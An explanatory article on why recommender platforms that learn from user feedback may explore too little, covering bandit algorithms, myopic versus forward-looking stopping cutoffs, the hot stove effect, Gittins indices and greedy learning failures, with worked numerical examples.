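# Exploration incentives in recommender systems: why a platform that learns from user feedback may explore too little, and when that harms users

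## How a recommender learns from its own recommendations

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each user, such as videos, songs, news stories or products, from a catalogue too large to browse. Most recommender systems learn from users' reactions. Exploration means recommending an item partly to learn about it, even though another item looks better now, while exploitation means recommending the item that looks best on current information. Computer scientists and economists study how much a platform should explore, how much incentive it has to explore, and how the difference harms users.

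A platform learns how much people like an item only by showing it to them. Each recommendation both serves a user and gathers information, but the item that serves the user best today is often one the platform already knows well.

### The feedback loop

Facebook's Video tab is a typical case. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* (2025), the system gathers videos that might interest a user, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 1,000. Further models predict whether the user would like or share each video, how long she would watch it, and whether she would get past the 30-second mark. The system turns these predictions into a relevance score for the top 200 videos and shows the highest-scoring ones first. X works similarly. According to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*, the feed code that the company released in January 2026 scores posts from a user's history and the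 predicted probabilities of various actions.

The platform then records the user's reaction and uses it in the next round of predictions. The signals that Meta lists for predicting a like include the user's past likes and the number of views and likes the video already has. A video that nobody has seen has no views or likes for the model to use. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023), a survey, describes a loop in which users produce data, the data train a model, and the model serves the users.

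Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, explain that users react only to what the system shows them, so retraining on those reactions pushes it further towards what people have already watched and leaves much of the catalogue undiscovered. The Google short-video platform they studied holds billions of videos, but its ranking model scores only some hundreds per request. Early mistakes can therefore grow, because an item that is rarely shown generates little data to correct the model's initial bias against it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how such biases accumulate from one round to the next.

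Ordinary machine learning has no such feedback loop, because its dataset exists before training starts. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs has a label for every photograph, so it can learn the right answer even when it guesses wrong. A recommender's data has gaps created by its own past choices. When a platform shows a viewer a cooking clip, it sees whether she finishes it, but not how she would have responded to a woodworking clip in the same slot. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, trace the difficulty to this partial feedback. If every round revealed the reward of every option, always choosing the best performer so far would work well. More data of the same sort does not fill the gaps, because even ten billion recorded views include none of a video the platform never showed.

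A recommender can predict how viewers will respond to a new video from the video's attributes or other side information. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as the usual remedy for "cold start", the field's name for the difficulty of recommending new items. The prediction relies on how viewers responded to other videos, and if it is wrong, only views of the new video are sure to correct it.

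### The bandit problem

Mathematicians study this situation as the multi-armed bandit problem. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the name to a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently. In each round, an algorithm picks one of a fixed set of options, called arms, and observes only that arm's reward, which is drawn at random from an unknown distribution. For a news site, the arms are headlines, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. By contrast, an investor who puts a dollar into one stock every morning has no need to explore, because by evening she can see how every stock did, including those she did not buy.

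Suppose a video feed has one slot and two clips to choose from. A thousand viewers have seen a cooking clip and 400 finished it, so the platform knows that its finish rate is close to 40%. Four viewers have seen a new woodworking clip, and one finished it. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the highest estimated reward. If a finished view counts as 1 and an abandoned one as 0, the estimates are 0.40 and 0.25, so the algorithm shows the cooking clip. It makes the same choice for each later viewer, so nobody else sees the woodworking clip and its estimate never changes.

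Whether this is a mistake depends on how uncertain the clip's quality remains after four views. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of all new clips are good, meaning 60% of viewers finish them, and the rest are poor, meaning 20% do. The platform's belief is the probability it assigns, given its data, to the clip being good, and it starts at 50%. A good clip gets exactly one finish in four views about 15% of the time and a poor clip about 41% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the belief drops to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.41), or 27%. Given that belief, the probability that the next viewer finishes the woodworking clip is 31%, which is still worse than 40%.

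Suppose the platform shows it to 100 more viewers anyway. On average, this loses about 9 finished views compared with showing them the cooking clip, but 100 views are almost certainly enough to tell whether the clip's finish rate is 60% or 20%. There is a 27% chance that it is 60%, in which case every later viewer is 20 percentage points more likely to finish what she sees. Over 10,000 later viewers, the gain averages 545 finished views. The greedy algorithm doesn't count this gain because it compares only the clips' current expected finish rates, 31% and 40%.

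The present value of the 545 extra finished views depends on the platform's discount rate, which measures how fast the weight on future rewards falls. At a rate of r per week, a reward t weeks away counts for 1/(1 + r)^t of the same reward now. If all 10,000 later viewers arrived ten weeks from now, a platform with a rate of 5% a week would value the 545 views at 335 today. At 50% a week, it would value them at 9.5, about what it gives up by running the test. A myopic platform, which gives no weight to future rewards, never runs the test. In *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, Cao, Ma and colleagues similarly distinguish myopic algorithms, which maximize only the quality of the next recommendation, from forward-looking ones, which balance exploration and exploitation. Economists' standard model of this trade-off has one risky option and one safe option, much like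 the two clips.

Computer scientists more often ignore discounting and measure regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. If the best option has average reward μ* and the algorithm runs for T rounds, its regret is T × μ* minus its expected total reward. Suppose the woodworking clip is in fact good and the platform shows the cooking clip to a million viewers. The regret is 0.2 × 1,000,000, or 200,000 finished views. The company could not calculate this number without knowing the finish rate of the woodworking clip, which it did not show.

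### Three standard ways to explore

Epsilon-greedy picks the current favourite most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks at random from all the arms. With ε at 5%, the woodworking clip would get 2.5% of the views. The rule is wasteful because the clip would keep getting those views long after there was enough data to tell that it was poor.

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules compute the range of average rewards that is plausible for each arm given the data, then choose the arm whose range has the highest upper end. A common 95% interval for the finish rate runs from 37% to 43% for the cooking clip and from about 5% to 70% for the woodworking clip, so the rule shows the woodworking clip. Further views narrow that clip's range, and the rule stops showing it once the upper end falls below the cooking clip's.

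Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 paper by William R. Thompson, chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the data. The woodworking clip is the better clip only if it is the good kind, so when the probability of that is 27%, it gets 27% of the views. Its share then rises or falls with that probability.

These rules have very different guarantees. Foster and Rakhlin show that a greedy algorithm's regret can grow in proportion to T. They prove a bound that grows roughly as T^(2/3) for a well-tuned epsilon-greedy rule and roughly as √T for UCB. No algorithm can beat the √T rate in the worst case. Thompson sampling matches it on average over problems drawn from its starting assumptions. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of arms, the bound is 10,000 for epsilon-greedy and 1,000 for UCB.

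The guarantees concern the long run. Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) point out in *Competing Bandits* that an algorithm that does better in the long run may do worse at the start. A company that watches its weekly numbers will see those early results first. Su and colleagues add that it is unclear how much of the mathematical advantage remains in an industrial recommender, because feedback is noisy and arrives late, and engineers cannot test all the modelling assumptions behind the proofs.

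### Learning about a person and learning about an item

The platform learned something about a clip from the woodworking test, but platforms also need to learn about people. Su and colleagues distinguish between these two kinds of exploration. User exploration shows a person content that is new to her, which helps uncover interests she has not yet revealed. Item exploration gives new and little-seen content a chance to find viewers.

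The difference matters because different people benefit. Suppose the platform shows a woodworking clip to a devoted cooking viewer and discovers that she likes woodworking. She risked a dull minute, and her own feed improves if she stays on the platform. If the platform instead discovers that the clip is good, the benefit goes to its creator and to the thousands of viewers who come later. The early viewers gain almost nothing from that discovery because they have already watched the clip.

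Wang and colleagues at Google describe how a large short-video service learns about individual videos. For each new video, the system keeps an estimate of its satisfaction rate, the share of showings that satisfy the viewer. The estimate starts from a prior guess with two parameters, α and β. After N showings, of which S satisfied the viewer, it equals (α + S) / (α + β + N). The uncertainty shrinks as showings accumulate, and it shrinks fastest over the first few hundred. If α and β are both 1, for example, the standard deviation is about 0.18 after 4 showings with 1 satisfied viewer, and about 0.02 after 400 showings with 100 satisfied viewers.

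Such a rate depends on who saw the video, and a poorly chosen first audience can hold back a good one. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to choosing the best item for each user. Suppose Ana would finish the cooking clip with probability 0.8 and the woodworking clip with probability 0.6, while Ben would finish them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1. A system that picks the best clip for each user shows both of them the cooking clip, so neither sees the woodworking clip. Picking the best viewer for the woodworking clip would instead show it to Ana. The engineers built a filter based on this idea. It withholds a new video from any user whose predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's average, because they reasoned that showing it to a mismatched viewer wastes a test.

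In practice, the two kinds of learning happen together. *Optimal Sequential Recommendations* (2025) analyses a model in which users of the same type share tastes, items of the same type draw the same reactions, and the system learns about both users and items only from feedback. One user's reaction to an item is therefore evidence about all users of her type and all items of that item's type. Virtually all industrial recommenders use such similarities through collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked, or items similar to those the user liked before. Testing one user's tastes may therefore also improve recommendations for others.

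### Who pays and who gains

The platform, its current user, its future users, and creators who don't yet have an audience all have a stake in how much the platform explores. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, note that exploration can be wasteful and risky for the current user while mainly benefiting future ones, which some may consider unfair. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, interpret exploration as an externality that future users impose on the current one, meaning a side effect that one party's presence has on another. In the market that Aridor and colleagues model, however, users bring in revenue and supply data but also choose between platforms, and some may leave one that serves them badly while it learns.

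Creators benefit when exploration brings them a first audience. This benefit only partly overlaps with the benefit to viewers, because a creator benefits from exposure even when viewers would have been just as happy with something else.

The platform also learns from a reward that can differ from user welfare. Its data records engagement (clicks, watch time, likes and shares), while welfare is the value that people get from the recommendations over time. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) describes welfare as rarely measured. Engagement can be high even when welfare is low. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model users who have long sessions on a platform and derive very little from them. In the woodworking example, finished views count as engagement even though some of those viewers may regret staying up to watch.

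A platform's incentive to explore depends on who bears the loss, who gains from the information, and whether the platform counts that gain. In the example, 100 early viewers lose a total of about 9 finished views, and the platform's figures drop by the same 9. A myopic platform counts only that drop, while a forward-looking one also counts any later engagement that results, at a discount. Even the forward-looking platform has no direct reason to count what creators gain, what users learn on its service and then enjoy elsewhere, or any value that does not show up as a click or a minute watched. The figures can also miss some of the loss, as when a poor clip annoys people who still watch it to the end. An uncounted gain is therefore a reason to suspect that the platform explores too little, but does not prove it.

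## One risky option and one safe option: why a short-sighted platform stops too early

In economists' standard model of exploration, a platform chooses repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one. It already knows the safe option's average reward, so it learns nothing from choosing that option. It doesn't know whether the risky option's average reward is high or low.

A model with two options can help describe a catalogue of millions because larger problems sometimes break down into such pairs. *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2014) analyses a system that decides which items to forward to a user. Computing the best strategy for the whole problem directly is impractical, but the problem splits into many small ones, each with one unknown option and one known option.

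### The short-sighted cutoff

Let s be the average reward of the safe arm. The risky arm pays h on average if it is good and l if it is bad, where l < s < h. The platform's belief that the risky arm is good is p, so the arm's expected reward is p × h + (1 − p) × l. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, use this set-up as their running example. A greedy algorithm picks the risky arm whenever its expected reward is at least s, which happens when

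p ≥ (s − l) / (h − l).

The right-hand side is the myopic cutoff. It measures how far the safe reward is along the range from the bad outcome to the good one. For the woodworking clip, the cutoff was (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2), or 50%, well above the platform's belief of 27%.

The formula contains no term for the future. It gives the same answer whether the platform will serve one more viewer or ten million.

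### What one trial is worth

Suppose a podcast app has one slot on its home page. It can fill the slot with an established show that 60% of listeners finish, or with a new show that 90% will finish if it is good and 20% if it is bad. The app estimates a 50% chance that the new show is good. Enough people listen each day that a single day in the slot reveals for certain whether the new show is good.

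The new show's expected finish rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.55. The 50% chance that the show is good is below the myopic cutoff of (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 57%, so a myopic app sticks with the established show. Its estimates are the same the next day, so it makes the same choice again and never tries the new show.

A one-day trial lowers the expected number of finished episodes per listener from 0.60 to 0.55, a loss of 0.05. By the next morning, listener feedback reveals whether the show is good. If it is bad, the app goes back to the established show and loses nothing more. If it is good, the app keeps it and gains 0.3 finished episodes per listener every day from then on. The show has a one-half chance of being good, so the expected gain is 0.15 per listener per day.

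Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that the app puts today on a reward one day away, or 1/(1 + r) at a daily discount rate of r. The trial's value is

−0.05 + 0.15 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = −0.05 + 0.15 × δ/(1 − δ),

which is positive if δ is greater than 1/4. To turn down the trial, the app would need a discount rate above 300% a day.

The discount factor δ can also represent the chance that there will be a next period. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, points out that the expected number of further periods is then δ/(1 − δ). A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to 19 more periods, and a factor of 1/4 to a third of a period. The app should therefore run the trial if it expects to stay in business, with listeners who still care about these shows, for another eight hours on average.

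The same calculation gives a cutoff for a forward-looking app. A fully revealing trial pays if

p ≥ (s − l) / [(h − l) + (h − s) × δ/(1 − δ)].

If δ is zero, this is the myopic cutoff of 57%. The cutoff falls to 40% if δ is 0.5 and to about 12% if δ is 0.9. A new show with a 12% chance of being good will most likely fail, and trying it reduces finished episodes on the first day by more than 0.3 per listener on average. The trial is still worthwhile because the loss lasts one day, while the gain from finding a good show continues for as long as the app can use it.

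### A platform that learns one user's taste

A platform can rarely learn whether a person likes a genre in one day, since someone who likes it will still dislike some of its clips. Cao, Ma and colleagues model this gradual learning in *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* In their monopoly model, one firm recommends content to one user, who always comes back. Mass-market content is the safe option, and the user likes it with probability c. The firm also has two types of niche content. The user likes her preferred type with probability α and the other type with probability 1 − α, where α > c > 1/2.

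The parameter α measures how consistent her taste is. When α is close to 1, she nearly always likes one niche type and dislikes the other. When it is close to 0.5, her reactions to niche content are almost random, so the platform learns little about her from them.

The firm starts with a belief λ, above 50%, that she prefers a particular niche type, say woodworking over gardening. It updates λ by Bayes' rule as she reacts to woodworking clips. Time is continuous, so her reactions form a steady, noisy stream, and λ drifts up and down in small steps. At any moment, the standard deviation of these movements is proportional to

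λ(1 − λ) × (2α − 1) / √(α(1 − α)).

The belief therefore moves fastest when the firm is most uncertain and when tastes are consistent. When the firm shows mass-market content, it learns nothing about her taste, so λ does not change.

In terms of the earlier model, h is α, l is 1 − α and s is c. The myopic cutoff is then

λ* = (c − (1 − α)) / (2α − 1).

The myopic firm shows woodworking while the belief λ is above λ* and switches to mass-market content once λ falls to λ*. The switch is permanent because the belief then stops changing.

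A forward-looking firm also switches once and for good, but at a lower belief. To find it, Cao and colleagues write the value of carrying on as the sum of two parts. One is what the firm would earn by showing woodworking forever, and the other is what it gains from being able to stop if the signs are bad. At the best stopping point, carrying on must be worth exactly as much as mass-market content forever, and the two values must also have the same slope, or the firm could do better by moving the stopping point. These two conditions give

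λ̂ = λ* × (γ − 1) / (γ + 1 − 2λ*),

where r is the firm's discount rate, γ = √(1 + 8rv), and v = α(1 − α)/(2α − 1)², which is larger the less consistent her taste is.

This cutoff is always below λ*. It rises with r, because an impatient firm cares less about what it could do with the information, and approaches λ* as r becomes very large. It falls as α rises, because a correct match is then worth more and each reaction reveals more. If the formula gives a value of 50% or less, the firm never shows mass-market content, because by the time it no longer prefers woodworking to gardening, it would rather try gardening than mass-market content.

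### How many users lose the content they prefer

In one case that Cao and colleagues plot, α is 0.8, c is 0.7, r is 0.6 and the starting belief is 88%. Among many such users, 88% prefer woodworking. The myopic cutoff is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, and the forward-looking cutoff is about 58%. Both firms start by showing everyone woodworking clips, because the starting belief is above both cutoffs.

In the long run, either the belief about a user falls to the cutoff and she gets mass-market content, or it rises to practically 100% and she keeps getting woodworking. Beliefs updated by Bayes' rule don't drift up or down on average, so the average over all users stays at 88%. If a share x of users keeps getting woodworking under the myopic algorithm, whose cutoff is 83.3%, then x × 100% + (1 − x) × 83.3% = 88%, and x is 28%. With the forward-looking cutoff of 58%, x is 71%.

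The myopic firm therefore ends up showing woodworking to 28% of its users, although 88% prefer it. It stops showing woodworking to the other 60% because of an unlucky run of reactions. The forward-looking firm makes the same mistake with 17% of users.

These errors are so common because the firm stops at the myopic cutoff, where the probability that the user prefers woodworking is still 83%. Five out of every six users whom the firm moves to mass-market content therefore prefer the woodworking clips it has taken away. All the users who prefer gardening, 12% of the total, eventually reach the cutoff, and so do five times as many woodworking fans.

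The table gives the results for the same α, c and starting belief at other discount rates. The shares are percentages of all users.

| Discount rate | Cutoff | Users who get niche content in the long run | Woodworking fans moved to mass-market content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 58% | 71% | 17% |
| 2 | 71% | 59% | 29% |
| 10 | 78% | 45% | 43% |
| Myopic | 83% | 28% | 60% |

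Even a discount rate of 0.6 implies extreme impatience. The model scales its noise so that one unit of time carries about as much information as one recommendation, so at 0.6 a reward one recommendation away is worth only 55% of the same reward now. Users of a short-video app may watch dozens of clips in one sitting, so a firm with an ordinary financial discount rate would belong in the top row, where the cutoff disappears, as it does at any rate below about 0.35. In this model, a monopoly with ordinary patience would therefore eventually find every user's favourite type.

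The myopic firm gains nothing from learning on average. At the start, users like 72.8% of what it shows them (0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2). In the long run, 28% of users like 80% of their recommendations and the other 72% like 70%, so the average is still 72.8%. The firm switches a user only when woodworking and mass-market content look equally good, so the switch brings no expected gain. The forward-looking firm's rate rises from the same 72.8% to 77.1%, while a firm that knew everyone's taste would reach 80%.

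The forward-looking firm does worse than the myopic firm at first when it starts with less information. If the initial belief is 75%, the myopic firm shows only mass-market content, and users like 70% of it. The forward-looking firm begins with woodworking, which users like only 65% of the time. The share they like stays below 70% until the firm has moved about a third of them to mass-market content, and eventually reaches 74%.

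Planning ahead adds little value for a firm this impatient. At a starting belief of 88%, it raises the discounted value of a user by about 3%. The increase is largest, about 5%, when the starting belief is at the myopic cutoff, and it falls to zero at 58% or below. Cao and colleagues note that a firm that knows very little about its users also faces the longest and most expensive period of learning, which limits what it can gain from exploring. A company could therefore reasonably decide that a 3% gain did not justify building a more sophisticated algorithm, and end up recommending something else to most of its woodworking fans.

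### Why only one kind of mistake corrects itself

A platform can mistakenly keep a bad new item or drop a good one. If it keeps a bad item, it learns of the mistake from users' continued reactions. If it drops a good item, it gets no more reactions to that item and so can't find out that it was wrong.

The podcast example shows this asymmetry. Suppose the app now updates its belief after each listener and starts out 60% sure that the new show is good. Even a myopic app tries the show, because 60% is just above the 57% cutoff. If the first listener gives up partway through, the belief falls to 16% and the app drops the show. If she finishes it, the belief rises to 87%, but if the second listener then gives up, it falls to 46% and the app still drops the show. A good show loses one listener in ten, so the app drops 19% of good shows within two listeners and never discovers the mistake.

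The app also misjudges some bad shows. Four in a hundred get two finishes in a row, which raises the estimated probability that they are good to 97%. The app keeps playing these shows, but it eventually drops them all because listeners keep giving up on them.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, uses restaurants as an example. People return to the ones they like and avoid those that served them a bad meal, so they rarely find out whether the bad meal was an exception.

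Denrell and March show that learning by repeating what has worked can create a bias against new options and risky ones, even in a learner with no dislike of risk. They observe that people usually attribute this kind of caution and resistance to change to a dislike of risk. A feed full of familiar content is therefore weak evidence that users want familiar content, or that the company's managers are timid.

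The bias can appear even if the platform never drops an item completely. Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that it remains when a learner merely samples an option less often after poor results. He also shows that most Bayesian learners underestimate the option, even though rational beliefs are right on average. Both are true of the myopic firm. Its average belief stays at 88%, but it ends up too pessimistic about woodworking for 60% of users, right for 28% and too optimistic for 12%.

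Denrell and March find that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the bias, because the learner takes longer to abandon an option after a poor start. But the learner also persists longer with options that really are poor. If the podcast app gave every new show at least 20 listeners, for instance, it would keep almost all the good ones. It would also play every bad show to at least 20 people, whereas it now drops 80% of them after one listener.

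### The best possible rule, and why it still drops good items

With several uncertain items, a platform must decide which to try first and when to stop. This is a form of the bandit problem, which for decades looked unsolvable. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) repeat a story in which one eminent researcher, asked by another what he would say if someone had solved it, replies that the problem "is not of such a nature that it can be solved". The statistician John Gittins nevertheless found an exact solution for discounted problems in which the arms (here, the items) are independent and an arm changes only when someone plays it.

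An arm's Gittins index is the guaranteed reward per period that would make the platform indifferent between taking the guarantee forever and trying the arm with the option of switching to the guarantee later. The optimal policy always picks the arm with the highest index, and each arm's index depends only on what the platform knows about that arm.

Suppose the new podcast has a 50% chance of being good and a one-day trial reveals its finish rate. If δ is 0.9, its index is 0.84. Listeners would finish only 55% of its episodes on average, but the chance to try it is worth as much as a show with a known finish rate of 84%. Another new show is equally likely to have a finish rate of 70% or 50%. Its average is higher, at 60%, but its index is only 0.68. The app should try the show with the lower average first, because its good outcome is much better and the app can drop it after a day if it turns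 out to be bad.

Looking one step ahead is not enough to find this policy. Scully and Terenin illustrate this with a player who pays 1 to open each box and can keep only one prize at the end. She already has an open box with a prize of 10. Box A contains 14 with probability one half and otherwise nothing, and box B contains 18 with probability one fifth and otherwise nothing. After subtracting the cost of opening, box A on its own is worth 6 on average and box B 2.6, so a greedy rule stops at 10. The rule leaves out the player's option to keep the 10 if a box is empty.

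If she could open only one more box, she should choose A, which would give her 11 on average, against 10.6 for B. But she can open the other box if the first disappoints her, so she should start with B, which gives 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for starting with A. The indices, 12 for A and 13 for B, give the right order without a comparison of the two plans. The difference is small here, but in other examples the loss from looking only one step ahead can be arbitrarily large.

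Even this optimal policy sometimes abandons the better option for good. The result goes back to *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974), which models a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. Each price is an arm, and the seller learns about demand only at the prices she charges. Rothschild showed that a seller with a finite set of prices who follows the optimal discounted policy may never learn the true demand, as *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) recounts. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) extended this to discounted bandit problems with many arms.

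The reason is easiest to see with one risky arm (a new item), one safe arm and feedback that arrives in small steps. A forward-looking platform stops testing the item when its estimated probability that the item is good falls to some cutoff q. If q is above zero, a fraction q of the items it drops are good. It eventually drops every bad item, so for each bad item it also drops an average of q/(1 − q) good ones. If half of all new items are good, the platform drops about 11% of the good ones with a cutoff of 10%, and about 1% with a cutoff of 1%. To avoid dropping any good items, it would have to keep testing items that are almost certainly bad, and a platform with any impatience would eventually judge that the likely loss outweighed the possible gain.

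This result depends on impatience. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) calls it a myth that the Gittins index always leads to incomplete learning. Incomplete learning happens with discounting, but Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version of the rule leads to complete learning.

De Lara derives the optimal policy for a walker who must repeatedly choose between a short path through grass that may hide a snake and a long, safe detour. The walker takes the short path for a while, perhaps forever. If she switches to the detour, she does so immediately after a bite and never tries the grass again. If bites are in fact rare, she has overestimated their probability by the time she switches. She is following the best available policy, even though an observer might call her superstitious.

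A platform that has settled on an inferior item has therefore not necessarily explored too little, even by its own standards, because it may have tested the better item sensibly and been unlucky. Such failures are evidence of short-sightedness only if they are more frequent, or the tests briefer, than they would be for a platform that valued the future. In the case with 88% of woodworking fans, the optimal policy of a very impatient firm accounts for 17 percentage points of the failure rate, and myopia adds another 43.

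### Learning can stop without a safe option

In these models, the platform by assumption learns nothing from the safe arm. Harrison and colleagues show that a myopic seller can also stop learning when nearly every choice would give her information. In one of their examples, the probability that a customer buys at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x, and the seller doesn't know which. The two formulas give different probabilities at every price except 1, where both give one half, so any other price would help her learn which is right.

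Suppose she comes to believe that the second formula has a two-thirds chance of being true. The price that maximizes her expected revenue from the next customer is then 1. She charges it, learns nothing, and so has no reason to change it for the customer after that. But the best price is about 0.78 if the first formula is true and 1.33 if the second is. In either case, it would earn her more than the 0.50 per customer she gets by charging 1. A recommender could have the same problem with a video that two very different kinds of viewer enjoy equally. The video may be a sensible choice for a viewer whose taste is unclear, but the viewer's reaction won't show which kind they are.

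The remedy in this case is simple. Harrison and colleagues prove that the seller's belief approaches the truth exponentially fast if her choices always stay at least a minimum distance from uninformative ones. They also give two modified versions of the myopic policy whose total expected loss, compared with a seller who knows the true demand, stays below a fixed amount however many customers arrive. Both versions do so well in their simulations that the researchers see no practical point in searching for the exact optimum. A platform may therefore be able to avoid most of the harm from short-sightedness without solving the full planning problem.

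Short-sightedness does not always matter. In the item-forwarding model of *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, the optimal strategy forwards more items than the short-sighted one, but the difference vanishes as the number of items with feedback grows. The harmful mistakes come early, with new users, new items and unfamiliar genres.

### What the model leaves out

The platform in these models knows what good and bad items are worth and how common each kind is. A real platform has to estimate these numbers, often from data on the items it chose to show in the past. If it dropped many good items too early, its records will make new items look worse than they are, so it will stop showing them too soon even if it plans ahead.

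In the models, tastes and items also never change, which is why dropping an item for good can be optimal. If the established podcast slowly goes stale, or a listener who hated woodworking buys a house, the old belief becomes less reliable and a new test becomes worthwhile. The models also let the same content satisfy a user as much on the hundredth day as on the first, which makes the safe option look better than it is.

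Other simplifications understate either the risks or the benefits of exploration. In the monopoly model, the user returns however bad her recommendations are, so the firm risks only a few dislikes. If she could switch to another service, a bad recommendation made to test her tastes might drive her away for good. The firm also uses what it learns only to serve her, whereas a real platform can apply it to other users with similar tastes.

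Cao and colleagues count a like as one unit of profit for the firm and one unit of benefit for the user, so the firm and the user can disagree only about how much the future matters. For example, a patient firm may test more than an impatient user would want. The model does not represent clips that people watch to the end and regret.

The long-run percentages depend heavily on the assumption that feedback arrives in a smooth stream, which lets the firm stop exactly at the cutoff. If feedback instead arrives as whole likes and dislikes, one per recommendation, a single dislike takes the belief from 88% to 65%, far below the myopic cutoff. But a woodworking fan has only a 25% chance of ever giving more dislikes than likes, so the myopic firm wrongly drops woodworking for 22% of all users rather than 60%. A firm with a discount rate of 0.6 would stop at the same point, so the two algorithms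 would no longer differ. They would differ again if the firm were more patient and valued the next recommendation at 80% of the current one, because it would then continue after that first dislike.

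## When a greedy recommender never finds the better item, and when it does

The two-option models assume that the platform already knows one option well, but platforms often know little about any of their new items. A greedy algorithm can then settle permanently on an inferior item because the better one received poor early feedback. Economists and computer scientists call this a learning failure. The risk depends on how many good items there are, how much users differ, and how much the platform can infer about one item from another.

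### Two items with one trial each

Suppose viewers finish clip A 60% of the time and clip B 50% of the time, but the platform doesn't know this. It shows each clip to one viewer, then always shows the clip with the higher observed finish rate. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A's first viewer doesn't finish and B's first viewer does. A's observed rate is then zero. B's can fall but never reaches zero, because one viewer has already finished it, so the platform shows B to every later viewer.

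This failure permanently reduces finished views by 0.1 per viewer, so expected regret is at least about 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 finished views per viewer, or 20,000 over a million viewers and 40,000 over two million. For any given pair of clips, the regret of a well-designed exploring algorithm grows only with the logarithm of the number of viewers, so its average loss per viewer shrinks towards zero.

The greedy algorithm can fail in other ways. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) sorts the possibilities by which first trials succeed. If only A's does, which happens 30% of the time, the platform shows A forever. If neither does (20%), it picks at random until a viewer finishes one of the clips, then stays with that clip, which is B in 5 cases out of 11. If both succeed (30%), the choice stays open, and A's average may still fall below B's and stay there. Overall, the platform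 ends up with B a little over a third of the time.

An average over these cases doesn't show how much the results vary. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with two options, whose success rates are 90% and 10%. With probability 81%, the greedy algorithm has no regret after the first trials, but with probability at least 1%, it never finds the better option. A company that runs the algorithm once can't easily tell which case it is in.

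### More trials at the start

One remedy is to test each clip on more viewers first. The recommender still fails if A's average after these trials is below the lowest level that B's average ever reaches. With ten trials, this is more likely than every early viewer of A giving up, which has a probability of 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gives a lower bound on the probability that a greedy algorithm fails to find the better item. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, see all past ratings of two products, choose one and rate it. If each customer picks the product with the higher average rating, the customers together behave like a greedy algorithm. With N initial ratings of each product, the probability of failure is at least proportional to 1/√N, as long as the difference in quality is small compared with 1/√N.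 A hundred times as much initial data therefore lowers this bound only tenfold.

The bound falls much faster once there is enough data to distinguish the products. With success rates of 60% and 50%, this takes around 100 trials of each product, and B still has the higher average about 7% of the time at that point. With rates of 51% and 50%, it takes around 10,000 trials of each, although choosing the wrong product then lowers the success rate by only 1 percentage point instead of 10.

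The same paper also considers customers who don't take average ratings at face value. An optimist judges a product by the upper end of the range that its ratings make plausible, and a pessimist by the lower end. The 1/√N bound holds however pessimistic customers are. With optimists, the chance of failure falls exponentially as the range widens. But if the width is fixed, some chance of failure remains, so regret still grows in proportion to the number of customers. UCB rules avoid this by widening the range as the number of customers grows.

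A small share of strongly optimistic users is enough to prevent most failures to find the better product, because they keep trying it until everyone else sees from its ratings that it is better.

Banihashem and colleagues found similar results in simulations with 1,000 customers. Failure rates were substantial when the success rates were 55% and 45%, or 51% and 49%, and they rose with pessimism.

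Even a platform whose initial expectations are right on average can have this problem. Suppose such a platform expects viewers to finish a new cooking clip 50% of the time and a new woodworking clip 40% of the time. If it updates these expectations by Bayes' rule and always shows the clip with the higher expected rate, the probability that it never shows the woodworking clip is at least 10%, the difference between the two initial rates.

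The platform initially expects cooking to beat woodworking by 10 percentage points, and Bayesian updating leaves that expectation unchanged on average. The platform first tries woodworking only when the expected difference has fallen to zero or below, so the cases in which it never tries woodworking must bring the average up to 10 points. Since no difference can exceed 100 points, these cases have a total probability of at least 10%. In some of them, the woodworking clip is the better one.

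### Users who try several items

Customers who choose only once gain nothing from exploring. But someone who will watch several clips has a reason to try an uncertain one early, because she can use what she learns for the rest of the session. If every user explored a little, the platform might learn enough without exploring on purpose.

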